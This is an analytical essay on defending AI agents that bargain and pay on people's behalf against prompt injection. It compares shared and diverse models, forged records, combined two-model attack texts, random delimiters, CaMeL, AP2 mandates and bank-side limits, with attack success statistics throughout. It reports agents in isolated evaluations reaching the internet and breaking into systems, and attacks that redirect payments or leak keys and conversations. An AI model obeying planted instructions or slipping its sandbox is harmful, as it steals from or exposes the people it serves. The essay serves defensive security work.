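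Because of random sampling, an attack that works on one copy of the model could fail on the other. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group chat in which one agent gave away a secret and two others did not repeat it, although a prompt that worked well on one agent was generally likely to work on others. In a separate system, a prompt that had failed in all five trials succeeded in three out of five when the testers repeated it up to 15 times. Such luck protects much better against a single attempt than against a persistent attacker. It also doesn't help the buyer if the attack fails on the seller's agent but gets the buyer's agent to send $600 to a stranger.

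Finally, people also fall for the same frauds. Laurmaa compares the Check Point result to Solomon Asch's 1950s psychology experiments, in which people often went along with a majority that was clearly wrong. A human seller might also keep quiet about a clause that takes away the buyer's right of return. The comparison with people shows that a human on the other side was never as good a safeguard as intuition suggests, but it doesn't make two copies of a model any safer. Someone attacking an agent can first practice on another copy of its model, which is impossible with a particular human seller.

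## Whether using different models on each side helps

A copy of the buyer's model makes a poor second check because the same adversarial texts tend to fool both. The seller's agent could run a different model instead. How much this helps depends on whether the two models have different weaknesses and whether the replacement is easier to fool.

### The case against monoculture

A monoculture is a population of computers that all run the same software, like a region where every farmer grows the same crop. In 2003, Microsoft Windows ran on most of the world's computers, and worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly among them. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, blamed the monoculture, because nearly every computer a worm reached had the same flaws. They argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that can also reach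 the spares, and that only using different kinds of computers and operating systems can limit that damage. The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft, but the argument holds regardless of the association's motives.

Geer and colleagues were concerned with how much of society a single attack could bring down. If half of all laptop buyers and sellers used one AI model and half used another, an attack that worked on only one model would endanger only half of the agents. But within a single sale, the second agent adds a check only if the two agents fail on different texts. Using different operating systems helps because a worm written for Windows generally can't run on Unix. But every language model can read an instruction planted in plain English, and the best attacks often transfer between models.

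### Separately written programs

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s with separately written programs, an approach called N-version programming. Some systems used just two versions, including the Airbus A310, where a lasting disagreement between the programs disconnected the automatic control of the wing flaps, and a Swedish railway, where disagreement turned the signals red. A sale between two agents works in much the same way because either agent can stop the deal, so the danger is that both make the same mistake.

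In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. After each version passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Every version was right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

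About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared mistakes. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explain such mistakes in their theory.

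The averages hide large differences between pairs. Of the 90 pairs of programs from different universities in which both programs sometimes failed, 54 never failed on the same input. In the worst pair, both failed on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. Two laptop traders with different AI models could similarly be well protected or hardly protected, and they can't tell which from the models' names.

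The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming could be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the experiment.

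In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They used 23 models, run in five coding systems such as Claude Code and Codex, to write programs in three languages. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many made the same geometric error about the smallest circle that can enclose three points.

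Using a different coding system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of same-system pairs and 55 percent of different-system pairs.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387 and was easy to outvote. The worst trio still failed 419 times, probably because at least two of its members shared the geometric error. Diversity removed errors unique to one program much better than shared ones, and a laptop sale has no third agent to break a tie.

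### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent, respectively.

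After accounting for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed only 2 percentage points more often on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20 percent got none.

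This measure of agreement has a gap, because it starts from questions that both models got wrong and ignores how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that covers all the questions. It starts from the probabilities the two models assign to each possible answer, and calculates how often they would agree if each drew its answer from those probabilities. It then compares this with the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

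CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80 percent on questions with five options. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and pick the same wrong option 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4), so chance agreement is 65 percent. If they agree 79 percent of the time, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

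Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Four studies from 2026 report error correlations for newer models or other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models judge which of two answers was better. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 open models estimate quantities nobody would know exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers forecasts, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* covers 62 tasks.

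| Study | Correlation between different models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 0.91 between two answers from the same model |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.74 to 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.12 between Claude and Gemini | 0.90 on average within a group of lower-scoring models |

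The last row goes against the trend, because Claude and Gemini were the two best models in that test. Correlations measured on one task are therefore a poor guide to correlations on another. But in three of the four studies, different models shared a large part of their errors.

The judging study allows a rough comparison of pairs. The leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each erred on about 8 percent of questions. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, any two of them would both err on about 4.8 percent of questions, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent. The small open models erred on about 34 percent. A small model and a leading one would both err on about 3.6 percent. Replacing one leading model with a small one therefore prevents about a quarter of the joint errors, but the party that switches gets a model that errs four times as often.

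In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on so few problems, but pairwise correlations appear to understate how often all the models fail at once.

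All of these were ordinary mistakes. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment closer to an attack. One agent wrote a plan, another carried it out and a third reviewed it, all on the same model. Wang planted instructions in the material the planner read. With GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, the plans changed, but the reviewer approved at least 95 percent of them. Two judges on other models found that the plans had drifted from the user's goal. Wang concludes that such systems need different models to be secure.

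The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. When all three agents ran GPT-5, the reviewer flagged 68 percent of the attacked plans, so sharing a model did not stop it from catching most of them. Wang counts these flagged plans as successful attacks, which makes GPT-5 look like the most vulnerable model in the study even though its reviewer flagged the most attacked plans.

### A different model can be a weaker one

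Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when a strong model relies on a weaker one. They asked coding agents 180 questions about invented facts, with the answers in a folder of files. They also planted forged records that supported a wrong answer. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had.

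In some runs the strong model searched the files itself, and in others it had to send a helper and rely on the helper's report. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weaker helper, and Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 questions ended with the forged answer:

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker helper | Strong model with equal helper |
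|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a note signed by a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, the same kind of note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |

The strong models did as well with an equally strong helper as they did alone, so delegation itself did no harm. With a weaker helper, the error rate rose toward the helper's own. The title slightly overstates this, because with five forged documents the pair made 75 errors, while Haiku alone made 136.

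These were forged records. When Wang and Mannby planted an explicit instruction instead, the models resisted it in every setting tested. The strong model had also given its helper a job and had no access to the files, whereas in the laptop sale the two agents are bargaining, both can read the contract, and neither works for the other.

The same danger arises when one agent relies on the other's reading, for example if the buyer's agent accepts the seller's agent's summary of the contract. But an agent may be less likely to accept a message from the other side than a report from a helper. When Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in both forms, the models adopted it in 85 percent of trials as a helper's result and in 46 percent as a message from a peer.

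The study also shows how two strong models from different companies respond to the same kinds of forgery when they read the files themselves:

| Forgery | Opus 5 misled | GPT-5.6 Sol misled |
|---|---|---|
| Note signed by a senior archivist | 0.6% | 0% |
| Five forged documents | 0.6% | 55% |
| Correction notice | 17% | 96% |
| Correction notice without the two clues | 97% | 100% |

The five forged documents fooled GPT-5.6 Sol about half the time and Opus 5 almost never, so a sale between the two would be fairly safe from them. The notice without clues fooled both nearly every time because nothing in it looked wrong. No choice of model is likely to help against a false record that a careful reader couldn't detect.

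These figures can go into the covariance formula. Suppose that both agents in the laptop sale read the same forgery, that each of the four kinds is equally likely, and that the two agents' errors are independent once the kind is known. The chance that the forgery misleads both is the average of the products in each row:

| Agents | Both misled |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 5 | 24.4% |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.5% |
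| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% |

Replacing one of two Opus agents with GPT-5.6 Sol makes joint failure more likely, even though the two sides then run different models. Replacing one of two GPT-5.6 Sol agents with Opus nearly halves the likelihood of joint failure. These results don't rank the two models in general, because the percentages would change with another mix of forgeries and the models worked in different software.

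A general rule does follow from the algebra. For any text, let pA and pB be the chances that it fools models A and B. Then

(pA² + pB²)/2 − pA × pB = (pA − pB)²/2

The right-hand side can't be negative. So if half the traders in a market use A and half use B, and buyers and sellers are in equivalent situations, pairing A with B never produces more joint failures than pairing each model with itself. In the example, joint failures average 39.9 percent when each model is paired with itself and 28.5 percent when the models are mixed. If everyone could switch to Opus, the figure would be 24.4 percent, so a better model can help more than mixing models.

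### One repair for everyone

Sharing one strong model also means that when its provider finds an attack that works, a single fix can protect every user of the hosted model. The provider can also see attempts against all its users, so it may notice a new attack sooner than several smaller providers would.

Suppose an attack compromises 50 agents a day. One victim in ten reports it, and a provider needs 20 reports to recognize the attack and then three days to repair the model. With one shared model, the attack compromises 200 agents before the provider has its 20 reports and another 150 during the repair, or 350 in total.

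If the same agents are split equally between two providers, an attack that works on only one of the models compromises 25 agents a day. It still compromises 200 agents before the provider recognizes it, but only 75 during the repair, for a total of 275. If the attack works on both models, each provider needs its own 20 reports, so it compromises 400 agents before the repairs start and 150 during them, for a total of 550. Splitting the agents therefore reduces the damage from attacks that work on only one model, but increases the damage from attacks that work on both unless the providers share their reports.

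The result is different if the attack is fast enough to compromise 50,000 agents a day, because nearly all the damage then happens during the three days of repair. The totals become about 150,000 agents for the shared model, 75,000 if the attack works on only one of two models, and 150,000 if it works on both. Detecting the attack sooner makes almost no difference in this case, and the damage depends mainly on how many agents are exposed at once. Geer and colleagues had this kind of attack in mind, such as a worm that can spread much faster than people can install repairs.

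Repairing a language model is also less certain than fixing an ordinary program. A programmer can often remove the faulty line of code, but a model trained to resist one attack text may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, compared software monocultures to fields of a single crop, which need ever more energy and fertilizer. A shared model could similarly need constant repair. People who run a downloaded copy also don't get a central repair until they install the new version.

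### Two attacks in one document

Using a different model on each side of a sale protects it best when no single text fools both models. But the attacker controls the whole contract template and can hide two passages in it, one to fool each model, and both passages can name the same clearing account.

An attacker may need few extra attempts to target two different models. At the contest's average rates, finding a text that works on Claude Opus 4.5 takes about 200 attempts and finding one that works on Gemini 2.5 Pro takes about 12, for a total of about 212. If the contract includes both texts, each works again half the time, and the two don't interfere, it compromises both agents in about a quarter of sales. The rate is the same for two copies of Opus and one text that works on each of them half the time.

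Two models can have almost opposite weaknesses and still both be misled by an attacker who combines attacks. In a simulation without files to search, Wang and Mannby compared how 18 models responded to a forged document and to an unsupported claim from another agent. The models that resisted one tended to fall for the other. The document misled Claude Sonnet 5 every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 percent of the time. The claim never misled Sonnet 5 but misled Gemini 43 percent of the time. Either attack alone would rarely mislead both models, but an attacker who could use both attacks might mislead the pair in up to about 43 percent of sales, if neither attack weakened the other.

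That condition may well not hold. A passage that fails to manipulate one model could still make that model treat the rest of the document as suspect, and a longer hidden text gives filters more to detect. The quarter and the 43 percent are therefore optimistic for the attacker.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure suited to this kind of attacker. It is the smallest number of different inputs that together compromise a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models. For a sale between two vulnerable models, it is 0.5 if one text can fool both and 1 if the attacker needs two. By this measure, using a different model on one side can at most make the attacker write a second text.

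Models with different names may still share vulnerabilities, because developers often train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied image classifiers on labels from a single teacher model. An attacker then needed substantially fewer altered images to fool 85 percent of them, although each classifier was about as robust as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower than the groups they came from. A buyer and a seller who pick different brands could therefore still be using models trained by the same teacher.

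### Making copies differ

Keeping one model and varying the copies would be cheaper. Microsoft took this approach in March 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to resist viruses and worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An attack that depends on exact details of one computer's memory can then fail on another computer running the same product.

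A similar trick for agents uses random delimiters. The software picks a new random string for each conversation, puts it before and after any outside document, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in between. The attacker can't guess the string, so they can't hide a fake end marker in the document to make the text after it look like the principal's instructions.

Random delimiters are hidden from the attacker, but an instruction planted between them can still work if the model obeys it. The role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that labels don't reliably prevent this. Every copy of the model shares this weakness, whatever delimiters it uses.

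Varied prompts have a similar limit. Suppose each agent gets one of ten system prompts at random, and a text written for one of those prompts works on three of them. The text would then compromise both agents in 9 percent of sales (0.3²). An attacker who knows that the prompts vary can test texts on all ten and look for one that works on nine, which would compromise both agents in 81 percent of sales. Variation is most useful against attacks that depend on exact wording, such as strings of gibberish tokens, and less useful against a persuasive lie.

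Tests on ordinary mistakes suggest that small changes to the same model make little difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that raising the temperature changed the error of a team of copies by about 1 percent at most. Giving each copy a different prompt helped somewhat, but the improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several changes. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of prompting judges and found that errors were as correlated across the two styles as within each. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds also shared more errors than different models typically did.

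Attackers who adapt have often beaten defenses of this general kind. Wang cites Pasquini and colleagues (2025), in whose work such attackers got around existing defenses against planted instructions. Paul and Nandy argue that protective system prompts fail because they are made of text, which is what the attacker manipulates. This work doesn't directly test random delimiters or varied prompts in a sale between two agents, but it gives little reason to rely on them.

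The warning in *Mind Viruses*, which did hold up, is a partial exception. It worked because of its content, not because it made the copies differ. If a buyer and a seller both add such a warning, their agents become more alike, and both sides are safer.

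## Checks that do not depend on either model

Even if the two sides use different models, the sale still depends on models. A check is independent only if it still works when both agents obey the attacker. A spending limit that the buyer's bank enforces meets this test, but the same limit in the buyer's system prompt does not, because it relies on the compromised agent to apply it.

With the earlier collection of 50 strong texts, adding a second copy of the model that can stop the deal lowers the attacker's success rate only from 4.5 to 4.05 percent. If the bank instead checks the payee against a list, and the list is wrong in one sale in 100 for reasons unrelated to the attack, the attacker gets the money in 0.045 percent of attacked sales, or about one in 2,200.

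*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model itself as untrusted. In an operating system, a small piece of trusted code called a reference monitor checks programs' requests against fixed rules, so the system doesn't rely on programs to behave well. The paper proposes the same for agents. The model could request any payment, but separate code would decide whether it happens. Attackers have kept finding ways around defenses inside models, first in image recognition and then in language models. Fixed rules are also easier to analyze, and making one stricter never allows something it used to block.

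A capable agent might still get around the monitor. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents in environments meant to be isolated reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software, then broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The researchers blame gaps in the isolation, since the service could make outside requests for agents that had no permission to make them. That explanation seems right, and the incident also shows how hard it is to build a monitor without gaps.

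### Spending limits and approved payees

Suppose the buyer's payment software is set to pay no more than $700, and only to accounts on a list. The poisoned contract fools both agents, and the buyer's agent submits a $600 payment to the clearing account. The amount is under the limit, but the account isn't on the list, so the software blocks the payment. The seller can set a similar rule to release the laptop only when the seller's own bank reports that the money has arrived.

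Getting the right account onto the list is the hard part, because the buyer has never dealt with this seller. If the buyer's agent copies the account number from the contract, the check depends on the agent again. The number has to come from a source the agents can't change, such as a phone call between the two people or a marketplace that verified the account when the seller signed up.

The rules also have to cover every way an agent can send out data or money. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran a basic network-testing command without asking. Instructions planted in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys through that command. A list of approved payees for bank transfers won't protect a buyer whose agent can also pay with a stored credit card.

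Writing good rules is harder for agents than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions once, but an agent's task changes with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that people often describe these tasks too vaguely to derive precise rules from. A language model could fill in the details, but then the check would depend on a model again. A laptop purchase is one of the easier cases, because a maximum price and a payee cover most of what could go wrong with the payment.

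### Signed purchase mandates

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents pay on people's behalf. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assume that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, and treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorized. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a Payment Mandate covering the amount, payee and payment method.

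AP2's first version mainly supports card payments, so suppose the laptop's seller is a shop. The purchase then works like this:

1. The agents agree on $600, and the shop signs a record of the checkout.
2. The buyer's agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. A screen that doesn't rely on a language model shows the mandates to the buyer. If the buyer approves, the software behind the screen signs them.
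4. The buyer's digital wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the record it signed, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses an agent to communicate.

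A buyer who won't be present can sign an "open" mandate with conditions, and the agent later completes the purchase with its own key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists conditions that include allowed payees, a range for the amount, acceptable items and a time window. If the mandate names the shop as the only allowed payee, the wallet provider must reject a payment to the attacker, even if both agents approve it.

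A valid set of mandates proves that someone with the right key approved certain terms and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the agent chose a good laptop or that the buyer understood the terms. The buyer's agent also drafts the mandates, so a poisoned contract can influence them before anyone signs.

#### Attacks on the protocol

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this weakness on an early version of AP2, using attacks that did not need to break a signature. They built a shop with four agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked for basketball shoes. When one product's description contained a planted instruction, the shopping agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten trials without the instruction. In six of the ten trials with the instruction, the choice clearly went against the buyer's stated wishes,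 such as the brand. In two of ten other trials, a malicious user got the system to reveal a different customer's data.

The test was small and used one older model. It measured which product came first, and a real buyer would still have had to approve the purchase. It didn't include a version with different models in the four roles, so it didn't measure the effect of shared weights.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the current version of AP2, released in April 2026. It cataloged 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk. No complete public AP2 system existed, so the researchers demonstrated the attacks on one they built themselves. Their results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would happen.

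In one demonstration, a buyer wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalog that such a purchase may need authorization for up to $80. A second agent is supposed to flag any mandate that exceeds the buyer's request, but a recent change to its prompt lets it accept the merchant's explanation. The draft mandate allows $80 and doesn't restrict the payee. The screen presents both as room for adjustments at checkout. The buyer approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

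Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code reject any maximum above the buyer's original limit. They also recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and indicate when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. In this example, these measures would have stopped the overcharge even if every agent had been fooled.

Other demonstrations targeted the software around the agents. In one, a web address that differed from the real one by a single character made the shopping agent fall back to an older version of AP2, which lacks some defenses against reusing a mandate. In another, a payment company that served many merchants gave one of them a payment token belonging to a rival's customer. The analysis also covers buyer and seller agents that use the same tool server. Anyone who controls that server can feed false information to both sides, whichever models they run.

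### Separating instructions from text

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends CaMeL, a design that keeps the principal's instructions apart from outside text by dividing the work between two models. A planning model sees only the principal's request and writes a short program. A reading model processes outside text but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

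For the laptop, the planning model might write:

```
contract = open_page(contract_address)
account  = reader("Which account does it name?", contract)
pay(account, 600)
```

The planning model writes these lines before anyone opens the contract, so the hidden passage can't add a fourth line that emails the buyer's private files to the attacker. The passage can still make the reading model return the clearing account, and the third line will then pay it. CaMeL can prevent this only if someone writes a rule that stops the interpreter from paying accounts taken from an outside document.

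Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-agent tasks and found that CaMeL's protections lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return.

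Haggling could suffer more than most tasks because a good reply depends on what the other side just wrote. If the reading model drafts the replies, an attack in the counterpart's message could influence their wording and any price they suggest. A program can also contain a choice, such as paying if the seller accepts and raising the offer otherwise. Planted text can affect which option the program takes, though it can't add a new one.

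Another limitation, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that the programs use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to work out in advance where data will go.

#### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both followed their programs. But the coordinating agent included a summary of the data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

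The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this gap if even one tool returns untrusted text. Their solution gives agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees.

They then ran 949 attack cases on each of the five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection. The cases came from an existing benchmark, so the results don't show how well the design would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The two-channel version reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

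In the laptop sale, the buyer's software should treat every message from the seller's agent as data. That would stop the seller's agent from adding steps to the buyer's program. But the seller's agent could still add steps if the buyer's negotiating agent passed those messages to the firm's separate paying agent as part of an instruction.

### Limiting where data can go

Some attackers want information, such as the $500 minimum that the laptop's seller would accept. With information-flow control, software labels each piece of data and uses the label to restrict where the data can go. If the seller labels the minimum as private, the software could block any message that carries it to the buyer's side, even after an attacker has jailbroken the seller's agent.

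However, a language model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that software must currently assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model has read. Every offer from the seller's agent would then count as private, so the agent couldn't negotiate. Searching messages for the number 500 would be a weak substitute, because a compromised agent could express the figure another way.

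A simpler method is to keep the minimum out of the agent's context. Separate software stores it and tells the agent only whether a particular offer is acceptable. A compromised agent can still find the minimum by testing different offers. If the minimum is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, ten questions are enough, because each answer halves the range. If the software allows only three questions, the agent can narrow the minimum down to 128 possible values.

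Data-flow rules work better when the agent has no reason to send the data. A planted instruction once made ChatGPT's Mac app send users' later conversations to an attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. A rule that limited which servers the app could contact would have prevented the leak. Restricting destinations isn't enough if the agent needs email, since a planted instruction can make it put private data in a message that looks normal. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that CaMeL can catch such cases by checking where each message's contents came from.

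### Confirmation by a person

The buyer could also phone the seller before paying and read out the account number. The seller would say the account isn't theirs, and the theft would fail even though both agents had accepted the account.

Confirming a payment with the seller works only if the channel bypasses both agents. The buyer needs a phone number obtained before the sale or taken from the marketplace's records, because the attacker could have put its own number in the contract. A question in the marketplace's chat may go to the seller's agent, which would confirm the false information. The buyer also has to see the actual payee and amount, because a summary from the buyer's own agent is no more reliable.

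AP2 allows this kind of check. A merchant can bring the buyer back to confirm a purchase, and the buyer's bank can ask for approval in its own app.

People can miss problems too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that users may approve requests they don't understand, and the camera buyer approved an $80 limit that was on the screen. Frequent approval requests also defeat the purpose of having an agent. A buyer could reasonably ask for confirmation only when the payee is new or the amount is unusually high, as long as ordinary code decides when those conditions apply.

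### Combining several defenses

Paul and Nandy measured four defenses together on their team of six financial-analysis agents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 fixed texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and again report the highest rate for each attack. The baseline had only protective system prompts. These are the attack success rates for planted instructions:

| Defense | In outside material | In messages from other agents |
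|---|---|---|
| Protective system prompts only | 43% | 31% |
| Signed messages between agents | 43% | 2.8% |
| Filters on everything agents send and receive | 9.5% | 31% |
| Tools limited by each agent's role | 34% | 31% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 38% | 24% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Across all 14 kinds of attack, the average fell from 31.2 percent to 4.2 percent, though the reported category rates average 3.2 percent when weighted the same way as the baseline. The attack texts were not adapted to the full set of defenses. Paul and Nandy cite a survey in which adaptive attacks beat leading defenses more than 85 percent of the time.

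Only some of these protections work without a model. Ordinary code can check signatures and limit tools, but the filters include a trained classifier, and the monitor is itself an agent. The protections that don't use a model would also help less in the laptop sale than the table suggests. A compromised seller's agent can put a valid signature on a message with the wrong account number. Limiting tools by role stopped agents from using tools outside their jobs, but it wouldn't stop the buyer's agent from sending the payment, because paying is part of its job.

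A guard built on the same base model as the agent may share its weakness, because it has to read the same planted text and has learned to respond to it in much the same way. Guards can still be useful. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found agents vulnerable to 40 to 90 percent of attacks, depending on the model, and reports that monitoring the agents' messages was an effective defense. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers got past a model and its guard by optimizing a separate attack for each and combining them.

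### What still gets through

Fixed rules can't catch a bad deal that complies with them. A clause that removes the buyer's right to return a faulty laptop doesn't change the price or the payee, so the payment software would not stop the sale. A marketplace could require a standard contract, but that would protect the right of return only if the contract included it. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, classifies a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem rather than a security violation.

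A seller can also still persuade the buyer's agent to pay more within the limits. A seller who talks the agent up from $600 to $700 takes $100 without triggering the spending limit. A limit of $620 would reduce that loss to $20 but would also block some sales the buyer would have been happy with.

Limits make cheating less profitable. In the earlier rehearsal example, an attacking buyer earned $190 on average, compared with $100 for honest bargaining. If software outside the seller's agent refuses any price below $500, an attacker with the same 65 percent success rate earns at most $125 on average (0.65 × 200 − 5), and the seller breaks even instead of losing $65. Cheating is still more profitable than honest bargaining if the attack works in more than 52.5 percent of sales.

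The seller's minimum is also hard to keep completely secret, even when the agent never sees it. An accepted offer of $520 shows that the minimum is no higher than that, and a counterpart that trades with the same seller repeatedly can learn more each time.

### Who could impose the checks

No single party can impose all of these checks, because each sees a different part of the sale:

| Party | What it can see | Checks it could impose |
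|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own budget, private information and account details | Bank limits, a phone call, keeping its limit price from the agent |
| Model provider | What the model reads and writes | Filters, and separation of instructions from text if it also supplies the agent software |
| Marketplace | Both sides' listings, messages and registered accounts | Verified payees, standard contracts, holding the laptop until payment arrives |
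| Payment network | Amount, payee and Payment Mandate | Mandate checks, spending limits, extra confirmation |

A private buyer can set a bank limit today, but can't make a stranger's software check mandates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, assigns deterministic controls such as restricted permissions mainly to the companies that deploy agents. It assigns ongoing work on prompt injection to model developers. A marketplace that supplies agents to both sides is a deployer, and is well placed to verify accounts before any agent reads a contract.

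Payment networks can reach many marketplaces, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, is now developing the AP2 protocol as a common standard. But AP2 is designed to keep purchase details from companies that don't need them, so a card network could block a payment to the wrong payee without seeing that the contract took away the buyer's right of return.

A check that doesn't depend on a model can still be a shared weakness. If an attacker changes the seller's account number in the marketplace's records, every buyer's software that relies on those records will approve the wrong payee. A phone call to the seller would still reveal the change, because the seller knows the real number.
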